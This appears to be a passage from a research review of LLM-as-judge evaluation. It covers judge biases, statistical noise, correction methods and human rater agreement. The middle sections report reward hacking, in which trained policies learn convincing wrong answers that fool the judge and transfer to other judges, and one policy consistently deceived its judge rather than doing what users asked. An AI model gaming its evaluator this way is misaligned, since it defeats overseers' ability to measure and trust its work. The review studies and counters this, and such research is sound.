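| Judge both orders and call a split verdict a tie | +2.1 (+0.7 to +4.7) | −6.1 (−11.1 to −1.5) |
| Score five criteria from a rubric | +1.0 (−1.0 to +2.2) | −1.4 (−8.0 to +2.0) |
| Reason step by step before the verdict | +2.2 (+0.2 to +7.2) | +4.6 (0.0 to +13.0) |
| All three together | +4.7 (−0.5 to +11.5) | −4.6 (−13.0 to +4.0) |

Reasoning was the only remedy that helped on average in both tests. It also reduced the preference for markdown, from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. No remedy consistently reduced the preference for length.

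The drops in accuracy from judging both orders on LLMBar come partly from the scoring. LLMBar has no ties, so a split verdict, where the judge's choice changes with the order, always counts as wrong. Judging the same pair in only one order would be right half the time on average. On MT-Bench, people called about a quarter of the pairs ties, so a split verdict treated as a tie can count as correct. A win rate that counts a split verdict as half a win avoids the LLMBar penalty, so the LLMBar result is not a reason to show answers in only one order.

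Zarei and colleagues found that judges were most consistent across the two orders of the summaries when they could declare ties and had to write an analysis first. Together, these changes reduced disagreement between the orders by 44% to 65%, but either change alone sometimes increased it. Consistency improved largely because the judges called 51% to 67% of comparisons equal in both orders. The study had no human labels, so it can't show whether those ties were correct.

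Rubrics did little to reduce self-preference in the medical study, where the average bias was 1.22 places with a rubric and 1.26 without one. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) also found that the bias persists under rubric-based grading.

Panels of judges help less than their size suggests because their members share many mistakes, as ensembles of reward models do. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on how pairs of sentences were logically related, and compared their answers with the majority of 100 human labels per item. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so the nine votes carried as much information as about 2.2 independent ones. Compared with the best single judge, the panel was 0.2 points more accurate on one dataset, and 6.5 and 2.5 points less accurate on two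 others.

A team without labels can't know in advance which judge is best. On the first dataset, the panel was right on 72.0% of items, while its members averaged about 67.5%, so it still beat a randomly picked judge on average. A panel can also reduce the effect of family preferences if no model family dominates it. In Awuni and colleagues' tests, changing the mix of families altered 18.5% of pairwise results compared with a balanced panel.

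## What happens when a model is trained against the judge that scores it?

When a policy is trained against a judge, the judge can accept more and more of its answers without more of them being correct. This can happen even if the judge doesn't change, because the judge's false-positive rate is an average over the wrong answers the policy writes, and training changes which wrong answers it writes.

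Suppose a judge accepts 5% of careless wrong answers and 90% of wrong answers that read like a competent solution. If a tenth of a policy's wrong answers are convincing, the judge's false-positive rate is 13.5%, which may look tolerable in a test. If training raises that share to nine-tenths, the same judge's false-positive rate rises to 81.5%. Overoptimization of a reward model works much the same way, though one might expect a judge that can reason about an answer to resist it better.

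### A hidden check on a model that grades itself

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested this with Qwen3 models on GSM8K's grade-school math problems. A single model wrote four answers to each training question, then accepted or rejected each one without seeing the correct solution. Zhou then used DPO to train the model to prefer the answers it had accepted, and ran this cycle twice with 128 questions each time.

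Zhou switched off the model's usual reasoning and made it answer in a short fixed format. This kept accuracy near 20%, so that training had plenty of wrong answers to work on. A program checked the model's final answers to 1,319 test questions against the known solutions. Neither the judge nor the training process had access to this check.

For the 4-billion-parameter model, the judge's pass rate rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, averaged over three runs. Accuracy was 20.9% before training and 20.2% after. A frozen copy of the original judge also accepted more of the wrong answers, 89% instead of 65% on a subset of 128 questions, so the judge had not simply become laxer. These answers were shorter than the wrong answers it had accepted before, and were cleanly laid out but had faulty arithmetic.

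In a control experiment, Zhou kept the training method and data the same but rewarded answers that matched the known solution. Accuracy rose by about three points, and the gap between pass rate and accuracy changed by less than one point. The inflation therefore came from the judge's reward, not from DPO.

### What the pass rate is made of

An accepted answer is either right or wrong, so the pass rate p has two parts. With a as accuracy, TPR as the share of right answers that the judge accepts (the true-positive rate) and FPR as the false-positive rate,

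p = a · TPR + (1 − a) · FPR

Before training, 20.9% of the model's answers were correct (a). The judge accepted 96.4% of the correct answers (TPR) and 65.1% of the wrong ones (FPR). The formula gives 0.209 × 0.964 + 0.791 × 0.651 = 0.201 + 0.515 = 0.716, which matches the measured pass rate. Wrong answers already made up more than 70% of what the judge accepted. In the run that Zhou describes in most detail, training raised FPR to 90.6% and barely changed TPR (96.5%), so nearly all of the increase in the pass rate came from wrong answers.

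Subtracting accuracy from both sides gives the gap between what the judge reports and what is true:

p − a = (1 − a) · FPR − a · (1 − TPR)

The judge widens the gap when it accepts wrong answers and narrows it when it rejects right ones. Since FPR can't exceed 1, the gap can't exceed 1 − a, the share of answers that are wrong. Zhou compared this limit, calculated from accuracy before training, with the gap after training:

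| Setting | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap, in points | Gap after training, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning off | 20.9% | 79.1 | 73.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 32.0% | 68.0 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning on | 83.6% | 16.4 | 8.6 |
| Qwen3-4B on TruthfulQA | 89.3% | 10.7 | −4.1 |

The limit follows from arithmetic, so it would hold for any judge. The experiment shows how close the gap came to that limit when accuracy was low. On TruthfulQA, the gap was negative because the judge rejected more right answers than it accepted wrong ones.

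The gap can be small even when the judge is bad at spotting errors. With reasoning on, the judge still accepted 54% of wrong answers after training, but the policy gave few wrong answers. When a policy is usually right, the judge's average score may be nearly correct even if its verdicts on the remaining mistakes are close to worthless.

The same two rates help explain why accuracy didn't rise. *Checking the Checkers* shows that a right answer earns TPR − FPR more reward than a wrong one on average. In Zhou's experiment this difference fell from 0.31 to 0.06, so the reward gave the policy almost no signal about which answers were right.

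A judge's errors do much less harm if the policy can't learn to cause them. In one experiment covered by the review, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, and 75.9% with all the rewards correct. In another, researchers planted an error that a policy could trigger at will, and accuracy ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%.

A model trained against a judge doesn't always learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma 3 12B, the pass rate rose clearly in three of five runs and did not rise in the other two. The judge's pass rate can also become inflated without training. On programming problems, picking the attempt the judge rated highest out of 16 widened the gap between the judge's pass rate and the true one from 20 to 59 points, while the share of selected programs that passed hidden tests rose only from 27%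 to 29%.

### Errors that fool other judges too

An obvious precaution is to measure the result with a judge that took no part in training. Zhou gave the 4-billion-parameter model's answers to several such judges. In the table, the last column applies the formula for the pass rate to Zhou's figures, with accuracy at 20.9% before training and 20.2% after:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | All answers accepted, before → after |
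|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the judge used in training | 65% → 91% | 72% → 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% → 77% | 65% → 80% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% → 92% | 81% → 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% → 57% | 54% → 58% |
| Panel of the Qwen 4B, Gemma and Llama judges, all of which must accept | 44% → 55% | 50% → 57% |

A team that used Gemma as an outside check would have seen the pass rate rise by 12 points and might have concluded that training had worked. Even the strict panel's scores would have suggested progress. The table shows the run with the least inflation. Across all three runs, the panel accepted an average of 65% of wrong answers after training.

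If the three judges' errors had been independent, the panel would have accepted about 47% of the wrong answers in this run instead of 55%. The errors of Kohli's nine judges overlapped similarly. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used a panel to check product data, found that 21 judge configurations were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. Errors correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same family and at 0.34 between judges from different families.

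Training the policy against the panel taught it to satisfy all three judges at once. The panel's acceptance rate for wrong answers rose from 41% to 73%, and Qwen3-14B's rate rose from 56% to 85%, although it was not on the panel.

Public win-rate tests have the same problem. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B against a small judge that reasons before it scores. On Arena-Hard v2, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the resulting policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. A version trained on pairwise comparisons scored 86.2% on hard prompts, about level with o3. When the researchers read roughly 100 of the first policy's outputs, they found that it consistently deceived the judge instead of doing what the user had asked. They rewrote the grading instructions several times but could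 not stop this.

Errors that fool one judge do not always fool another. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) collected wrong answers that had fooled three Qwen2.5 judges during training and showed them to Llama 3.2 3B. Answers that had fooled the weakest Qwen judge hardly fooled Llama, while those that had fooled the two stronger judges fooled it in part.

### Separate judges and larger models

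In Zhou's main experiment the policy was its own judge, which is an unusually easy target. Wang trained two small Qwen2.5 policies against separate, frozen judges, using GRPO on GSM8K. The table shows results for the 0.5-billion-parameter policy, which started at 33% accuracy. Before training, Wang measured each judge's AUC, the probability that it scores a random right answer above a random wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance.

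| Judge | AUC | Answers accepted, before → after 150 steps | Accuracy after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 47% → 58% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 57% → 91% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 60% → 88% | 30% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.829 | 59% → 94% | 21% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.759 | 62% → 100% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 68% → 100% | 9% |

None of the 12 combinations of policy and judge raised accuracy by more than four points at any stage. Training generally made a smaller share of wrong answers newly acceptable to judges with a higher AUC (rank correlation −0.69). Across model families, a judge's size predicted this share less reliably, as the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters show.

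Wang also trained both policies on correct answers. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy then gained 5.4 points, so the judges were the reason it had not improved when trained against them. The smaller policy gained only 2.2 points, which is within the margin of error, and it might not have improved much under any reward in so short a run.

In Wang's logs, the accuracy of the larger policy's randomly sampled answers rose by 23 points after 50 steps with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge. When the policy always chose its most probable next token, accuracy rose by only 3.5 points, again within the margin of error. Training had mostly made the policy's samples agree with the answer it already favoured, so the 23-point rise could easily have misled a team.

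Larger models can become more accurate by training against a judge before they begin to exploit it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. Accuracy on held-out problems rose from slightly below 67% to a peak of 72.6% and then fell, while the judge's reward kept rising. When the model was instead rewarded for correct answers, accuracy peaked at 77.3%. The judge's scores did not show when accuracy had peaked, so a team without an answer key would not have known when to stop training.

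Kenton and colleagues then added a critic, which earned reward by persuading the judge that the solution was wrong. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level for much longer. The critic needed a word limit because in early trials it wrote at great length and won almost every time. The model exploited the judge faster when the judge compared two solutions, as in a win-rate evaluation, than when it saw only one.

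### Having the judge answer first

On GSM8K, Zhou reduced the judge's false-positive rate to 1.2% by requiring it to write down its own final answer before making any comparison, and to accept the policy's answer only if the two matched. This worked even though the policy's answer was visible throughout. Telling the judge only to solve the problem itself before grading still left it accepting 71.9% of wrong answers, apparently because it had already read the policy's answer.

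A judge that works out its answer independently can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. Its false-positive rate therefore can't exceed its error rate, which was about 7% here. The first judge's false-positive rate was 71.9%, about ten times that limit, which is how Zhou could tell that it was not working independently.

Zhou also used a stricter version of the judge as the training reward. This judge solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer. Over three runs, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but the policy's accuracy stayed flat.

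The judge in these tests solved problems far better than the policy, which had its reasoning switched off. When the test was repeated with Gemma, the judge that solved problems first could write up to 2,048 tokens, compared with 256 for the ordinary judge, and the extra reasoning may explain some of the improvement there. On programming problems, committing to a solution first narrowed the gap from 38 to 23 points for an 8-billion-parameter judge but widened it from 59 to 64 for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

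*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* found the same dependence in a search over small Python programs. On one task, 90 of 96 programs in the first run and 93 of 96 in the second scored well with an ordinary judge but failed hidden tests. Having the judge commit to its own solution first cut this to zero in both runs. On another task the judge's own solution was faulty, and the number of such programs rose from 37 to 50 in the first run and from 41 to 75 in the second. Testing a few of the judge's solutions to each task predicted whether committing first would help or hurt, and cost pennies.

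The paper also checked the default judge settings of eight popular evaluation tools. None of the 24 relevant settings made the judge commit to its own answer first, and nine instructed it to work through the problem with the answer in view, which Zhou had found ineffective.

Matching answers works only when a task has one right answer that a program can recognise. A judge can't grade a cover letter by writing its own and checking for a match, because good letters differ. Zhou suggests that a judge could instead commit to a list of criteria or a set of tests, but did not try this. Most of this evidence comes from policies with fewer than 15 billion parameters.

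### Predicting exploitation before training

Zhou estimated the risk in advance by multiplying the judge's starting false-positive rate by the policy's error rate. For the 4-billion-parameter model, this gives 0.651 × 0.791, or 0.51. The score put Zhou's settings in roughly the right order of severity. Wang looked for a better predictor by screening eight others and testing the best on three new judges. It did no better than AUC, which ranked all three judges correctly, though a random ordering would be correct one time in six.

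Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) had more success with a narrower question in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*. They listed 14 known kinds of response that contain no solution but that some judges accept, and asked which one a policy would exploit first. Their judges had the correct answer to compare with, so a reference answer does not fully protect a judge from being exploited.

Their score, called exposure, is the expected number of rewarded responses of each kind per training step:

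exposure = responses per step × how often the policy produces the flaw × how often the judge accepts it

With 256 responses per step, a flaw that appears in 4% of responses and gets past the judge 60% of the time has an exposure of about 6.1 missed cases per step. A flaw that appears in 0.5% of responses and gets past the judge 90% of the time has an exposure of about 1.2. The policy should therefore learn the first flaw sooner, even though the judge is more likely to miss the second when it appears.

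Lyu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy in 36 main runs with seven judges. In 12 of them, the policy exploited a flaw in its judge, and the first flaw it exploited was always the one with the highest exposure. The judge's false-positive rate alone predicted the correct flaw in six runs, and the policy's habits alone did so in two. In six further runs, the researchers recorded their predictions before training and were right about both the flaw and the approximate timing in all six.

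The researchers had to plant the flaws in the policy's fine-tuning data, because the original policy produced them only 19 times in about 175,000 responses. The method also gives no warning of flaws that nobody has listed. All the exploitation happened on hard questions. Few other answers earn a reward there, so GRPO gives an accepted non-answer about 2.6 times as much weight as it does on easy questions.

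Undeserved reward can be predictable and still do little damage to a policy. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied programming tasks scored by test suites instead of a judge. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the model before training and counted those that passed the usual three or so tests but failed about 100 extra ones. This count predicted well where undeserved reward would appear in training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. The weak tests inflated the reward by 8.4 points, but on new tasks the policy trained on them ended only 0.2 points behind one trained on the extra tests. The policy seems to have kept making its old mistakes without learning new ones.

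### Does a better judge give better training?

Wang's results suggest that a judge's accuracy matters, and *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests the same for open-ended questions in medicine and science. Its stronger training judge agreed with a reference panel on 92% of verdicts, compared with 76% to 82% for the weaker one, and the policy exploited the stronger judge less. But the panel still rejected 15% to 28% of the improvements that the stronger judge newly credited.

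Among good judges, as among good reward models, accuracy is a much weaker guide to how well the trained policy will score. Liu and colleagues trained several judges to imitate a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, and measured their agreement with it on a scale where 100 is perfect. A 14-billion-parameter judge that scored answers without reasoning reached 87.8, or 89.7 with a rubric. A 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned first reached 85.9. Policies trained with the larger judge, with or without the rubric, eventually got poor scores from gpt-oss-120b, while those trained with the smaller one got excellent scores. But the excellent scores included those of the Llama policy that deceived its judges, so they are not evidence of better answers.

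In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared two ways for the same judge to score answers. For each rubric item, the judge either gave a yes-or-no verdict on whether the answer met the criterion or rated the answer from 0 to 10. Training on ratings produced the better policy in 10 of 16 comparisons, and in seven of eight when GPT-OSS-20B was the judge. Yet GPT-OSS-20B was less accurate with ratings than with yes-or-no verdicts in all four settings tested.

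Ratings probably helped because they produced fewer ties, and ties give GRPO no learning signal. Razin and colleagues' work on reward variance would predict this.

In this study, the more accurate way of judging was sometimes also the more useful one for training. Asking the judge to grade a whole rubric at once usually made its verdicts less accurate and the trained policy slightly worse. Most differences between policies were small, often a point or two out of 100. The final grader, GPT-OSS-120B, is also a larger relative of GPT-OSS-20B, one of the training judges, so some of the advantage of ratings with GPT-OSS-20B could reflect preferences that the two models share.

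## How can a real gain be told apart from noise and judge error?

Noise shrinks as evaluators add questions and training runs, so they can calculate how large a gain has to be before chance is an unlikely explanation. A judge's systematic errors don't shrink this way. To measure them, evaluators need human labels or an answer key, and the labels have to cover the trained model's own answers.

### Sampling error

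A benchmark's questions are a sample of all those its developers might have asked. The standard error estimates how much a score would typically vary from one such sample to another. For a score p on n questions,

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

A score of 80% on 1,000 questions has a standard error of 1.3 points and a 95% confidence interval of about 77.5% to 82.5%. The difference between two such independent scores has a standard error of 1.8 points, so a rise from 80% to 82% could easily be chance.

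Teams usually give the same questions to the model before and after training, and Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing the two question by question. Suppose training corrects the answers to 6% of the questions (g) and spoils the answers to 4% (l). The other 90% add nothing to the difference, and the formula becomes

standard error of the gain = √((g + l − (g − l)²) / n)

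The gain is still 2 points, but its standard error is now 1.0, so the 95% interval runs from just above zero to about 4. The added precision requires only keeping the result for each question.

Even so, a test of this size would miss a real 2-point gain about half the time. To detect a gain δ four times out of five, an evaluator needs about 7.85 · v / δ² questions, where v is the variance of the difference on a single question. Here v is about 0.10, so detecting a 2-point gain (δ = 0.02) takes roughly 2,000 questions. In Miller's example, where the variance is slightly higher, detecting a 3-point gain takes 969 questions.

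Related questions provide less information than the same number of independent questions. The reading test DROP has several questions about each passage, and when Miller accounted for this, the standard error of one result rose from 0.44 to 1.34.

Sampling several answers to each question reduces the noise that comes from the model's own randomness. In a hypothetical test with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest reliably detectable gain from 13.2 to 7.5 points. The evaluator has to average the ten answers to each question first, because they aren't ten separate questions. Miller advises against making the model less random just to reduce noise, since that changes the behaviour under test.

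The same methods work for win rates. If a judge awards only full wins and losses, a 50% win rate on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts has a standard error of 1.8 points.

### Variation between training runs

A question-by-question test compares two particular checkpoints. It can't show that the training method would produce the same gain again, because a run with a different random seed produces a different model.

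Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned models to reason in Greek and trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The gap of 7.7 points was larger than every effect of data or training recipe that they had been trying to explain. With a standard deviation σ between runs, a 90% chance of detecting a difference Δ between two methods requires about

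runs per method = 2 · (3.24 · σ / Δ)²

Their standard deviation was 4.4 points, so they would have needed about 11 runs per method to confirm their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 to confirm one of 3.2 points, neither of which was feasible for them. But that standard deviation is very uncertain because it comes from only three runs, and it mostly reflects one bad run.

Reinforcement learning runs can be more consistent. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports standard deviations below 0.5 points for a 32-billion-parameter model trained on code, and 0.7 to 1.0 for a 7-billion-parameter one. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), repeated GRPO runs varied by 0.2 to 0.9 points on the average of several benchmarks, but by up to 5.1 on the 30-problem AIME.

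Some recent gains are clear despite variation of this size, but others are not. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) compared a new method with GRPO at two model sizes, using the same three seeds for both methods, and the new method scored 1.9 to 2.4 points higher every time. In *QLPO* (2026), the new method averaged 69.0 and GRPO averaged 68.7, with standard deviations of 0.4 and 0.5, so the accuracy gain could be noise. The new method did shorten answers by 27%. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) tested an addition to GRPO with five seeds, and the 95% interval for its effect ran from −9.4 to +6.8 points.

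Significance can also depend on the seed. *Perturb the Thought, Not the Pixels* (2026) used a variant of GRPO to train models that read images. The variant's gain was significant with one seed (p = 0.0007) but not with another (p = 0.09).

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, retested published models under uniform conditions. These models had learned from mathematics problems, not human preferences. The table shows average accuracy and the standard deviation between repeated tests, with ten tests for each AIME and three for MATH-500:

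| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B, the starting model for the next three | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 | 84.9 ± 0.3 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 | 85.1 ± 0.8 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 | 86.6 ± 1.9 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 | 87.8 ± 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the starting model for the next one | 20.7 ± 3.8 | 8.7 ± 3.9 | 64.3 ± 0.5 |
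| Oat-Zero 7B | 28.0 ± 3.1 | 8.8 ± 2.5 | 79.4 ± 0.3 |

The retests found no significant improvement in the Open-RS models, whose developers had reported gains of 10% to 15% on AIME and two other tests. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that, of the models trained from R1-Distill, only DeepScaleR had robust gains across benchmarks. Training from base models such as Qwen2.5-Math produced clearer gains, though Oat-Zero's gain on AIME 2024 did not carry over to AIME 2025. Hardware also affected scores, with one model's AIME 2024 result changing by up to eight points between computing clusters.

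The verdict on STILL-3 may be a little harsh. The ± figures describe single test runs, and an average of ten runs is about three times as precise. STILL-3's six-point lead on AIME 2024 is therefore larger than variation between runs would explain (the standard error is about 2.3 points). But the lead comes from just 30 questions, and it was only 1.7 points on the next year's problems.

### Choosing the best checkpoint

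A team that saves many checkpoints and reports the highest test score will usually overstate its gain. Even if all the checkpoints are equally good, one of them will have been luckiest on that test. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for the bias, which in this simple case reduces to

average overstatement = κ · e

Here e is the part of each score's standard error that the checkpoints don't share, and κ is the average maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution. κ is 1.03 for four checkpoints and 1.77 for 16. In the earlier example, the difference between two models had a standard error of 1.0, so e is 1.0/√2, or about 0.7. The highest-scoring of 16 equally good checkpoints would therefore look about 1.2 points better than it is. With 100 questions instead of 1,000, it would look about 4 points better. If the true differences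 between checkpoints are as large as the noise, about half of the top scorer's measured lead over the average checkpoint is real.

Hu and Tang tested this with models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept the versions that scored best. After many rounds of selection using 16 questions, scores were 13 to 20 points higher on those questions than on new ones. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

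Choosing a model checkpoint on the same questions used to measure its gain introduces a bias that can account for almost all of that gain. In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) split the test questions for 75 training runs in half and picked each run's best checkpoint on one half. The chosen checkpoint beat the run's final checkpoint by 1.33 points on that half but by only 0.05 on the other.

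The obvious remedy is to choose the winner on one set of questions and report its score on another. If there are too few questions for two sets, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, suggest splitting them many times and averaging the results. This estimates how well the selection procedure works rather than how good one winner is. A small reserved set removes the bias on average, but individual estimates can still be wrong. Hu and Tang's were off by about 6 points with 64 unused questions.

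Selection bias can also make a team more cautious. If the starting model won an earlier selection, its old score is probably too high, so a later gain measured against it looks too small. Chen and Li (2026), in *When the Winner's Curse Protects*, use this to justify reusing old scores when testing an update. Reusing them makes false upgrades less likely and allows up to twice as many questions in the comparison for the same evaluation budget.

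### Correcting for the judge's errors

A judge that accepts too many wrong answers will still accept too many after a million questions. The correction rearranges the formula for the pass rate to find the true share of right answers, t, from the observed pass rate, q, and the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates (TPR and FPR):

t = (q − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Statisticians know this as the Rogan-Gladen estimator. It also works for win rates if human preference takes the place of correctness. Suppose a judge has a true-positive rate of 0.9, and the pass rate rises from 0.60 to 0.66 during training:

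| Stage | Observed pass rate | False-positive rate | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| After training, if the judge's error rates are unchanged | 0.66 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| After training, if the false-positive rate has risen | 0.66 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| After training, if it has risen slightly further | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.50 |

If the judge's error rates stay constant, it understates the gain, because a 10-point improvement raises the pass rate by only 6 points. But if training has raised the judge's false-positive rate to 0.40, the same 6-point rise reflects a true gain of only 2 points, and at 0.42 it reflects no gain.

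Evaluators therefore have to estimate the judge's error rates again on the trained model's answers. In Zhou's experiment with a model that graded itself, the false-positive rate rose from 65% to 91%. Correcting the final pass rate of 92% with the original error rates would have given an estimated accuracy of about 85%, when the actual accuracy was 20%.

### Combining human and judge labels

New error rates require new human labels, and a small sample gives imprecise rates. Suppose people label a random 100 of the trained model's answers in the third row of the table. About 52 will be right and 48 wrong, so the false-positive rate is estimated from 48 answers and has a standard error of about 7 points. Dividing by TPR − FPR, which is 0.5 here, then magnifies the errors.

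Prediction-powered inference uses the same labels more efficiently. It takes the judge's average over many answers and corrects it by the average difference between human and judge labels on a small random sample:

estimate = (judge's average on N answers) + (average of human label − judge label on n other answers)

If the judge accepts 66% of 10,000 answers, and accepts 66 of the 100 labelled answers while people accept 52, its acceptance rate on the labelled answers is 14 percentage points too high. Subtracting 14 points from the judge's 66% on the full set gives a corrected estimate of 52%. This correction removes the judge's bias on average, whatever its cause, provided that the human labels are right and the sample is random.

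With a poor judge, this estimate can be less precise than the human labels alone. A refined version therefore averages the two, giving more weight to the judge-based estimate when the judge's labels track the human ones closely. For this example, the methods have these expected errors:

| Method | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|
| Judge's pass rate without correction | 0.5, but 14 points too high |
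| Rogan-Gladen correction, with error rates from the 100 labels | 8.1 |
| The 100 human labels alone | 5.0 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 4.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference with the best weight | 4.3 |

The Rogan-Gladen correction does worse than ignoring the judge because it uses the human labels only to estimate the judge's error rates and discards their direct evidence of how often the model is right. With 100 labels per model and independent samples, even the best method leaves a standard error of about 6 points on the difference between two models. Confirming a 2-point gain would take thousands of labels, or fewer if people labeled both models' answers to the same prompts.

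### How many human labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that no unbiased method of this kind can do better than the weighted version when labels are yes-or-no and the sample is random. With plenty of judge labels, each human label is worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the true ones. In the example, ρ² is 0.28, so 100 human labels do the work of about 140.

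They also proved that ρ² can't exceed 0.5 when the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model is right. Such a judge can at best halve the number of human labels needed, however many answers it grades. This is a serious limit for developers of the strongest models, who may have no better model to use as a judge.

The limit applies even to judges with high agreement. If a model is right 90% of the time, a judge that accepts a random 90% of its answers agrees with the truth 82% of the time and gives the correct pass rate on average. But its labels contain no information about which answers are right, so using it doesn't reduce the number of human labels needed. Agreement is also a poor measure of bias. A judge with 85% agreement can overstate one model's score by 15 points and understate another's by 15, so without other information it can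 reliably rank only models more than 30 points apart.

In Dorner and colleagues' tests on MMLU and MT-Bench, model judges that gave yes-or-no verdicts reduced the number of human labels needed by less than half, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts helped somewhat.

Larger savings are possible when judging is easier than answering. If the judge makes only a fraction ε of the mistakes made by the model it evaluates, the maximum reduction in human labels rises from a factor of 2 to a factor of 2/ε. A judge that makes a quarter as many mistakes could in principle reduce the labels needed to an eighth.

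Some newer methods accept a little bias to reduce noise. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the model's true rate and the judge's two error rates together, choosing the values that make all the human and judge labels most probable. It also restricts each error rate to a plausible range based on the labelled answers. For example, if the judge accepted 19 of 48 wrong answers, the false-positive rate would have to lie between about 0.32 and 0.48.

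This lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with similar methods, which is equivalent to having roughly 10% more human labels. A version that estimated separate error rates for answers on which the judge was more or less confident lowered the error by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when labels were scarce. The ranges have to come from the trained model's answers, because ranges from before training could exclude the new false-positive rate and make the estimate wrong.

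Evaluators can also choose which answers people label. In *Metric Match*, Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026) first have several other models score every answer and measure how closely the judge's scores agree with the other models' scores. They then draw 20 random subsets and have people label the one whose agreement is closest to that of the full set. Compared with labelling a single random subset, the method reduced the average error by 18.7% and needed 32.5% fewer annotations.

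Metric Match estimates the agreement between the judge and people, not the policy's accuracy. It could help a team decide whether a judge is still usable after training, but the result can't replace the error rates in the correction formula. It also relies on the assumption that subsets typical for the other models are typical for people too, which is less likely to hold if the policy has learned to write answers that fool models in general.

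## Can human ratings settle what automatic scores leave open?

Human ratings can show which answers people like. Raters with enough time and the right materials can usually also tell which answers are correct, but quick ratings often don't show this, and RLHF may make quick ratings less reliable. The methods that use human labels to correct a model judge all assume that those labels are right.

### How often raters agree

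When two people compare the same pair of answers, they often disagree. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals compared pieces of work from their own occupation. They had the reference files and took over an hour per comparison on average, yet they agreed only 71% of the time, about as often as InstructGPT's labelers. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), experts agreed on 71.4% of judgments about research reports, with more agreement on law than on the arts. *TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80% agreement on pairs of chatbot answers and gives 60% to 75% as the usual range.

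Ratings can be useful even when annotators often disagree. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), two annotators favoured the same quality level 55.3% of the time, but annotators preferred the higher-quality output in 66.9% of comparisons. If two people each pick the better output that often and err independently, they would agree 0.669² + 0.331², or 55.7%, of the time. Averaging many such ratings would identify the better output.

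The paper on research reports treats its 71.4% agreement between experts as a practical upper bound for any model trained on the labels. The real limit depends on how the disagreements are spread across pairs. Suppose a share p of experts prefers the more popular report in every pair. Two experts agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 71.4% when p is 0.83. A judge that always picked the popular report would match a single expert 83% of the time and the majority of three experts 92% of the time.

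If instead all experts agree on 43% of the pairs and split evenly on the rest, two experts still agree 71.4% of the time, but no judge can do better than that. Real data probably lie between these two cases. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that models disagree with people mostly on texts that also divide people, which suggests that some items have no clear answer. The paper's own model reached 65.7%, so it may have more room to improve than the paper assumes.

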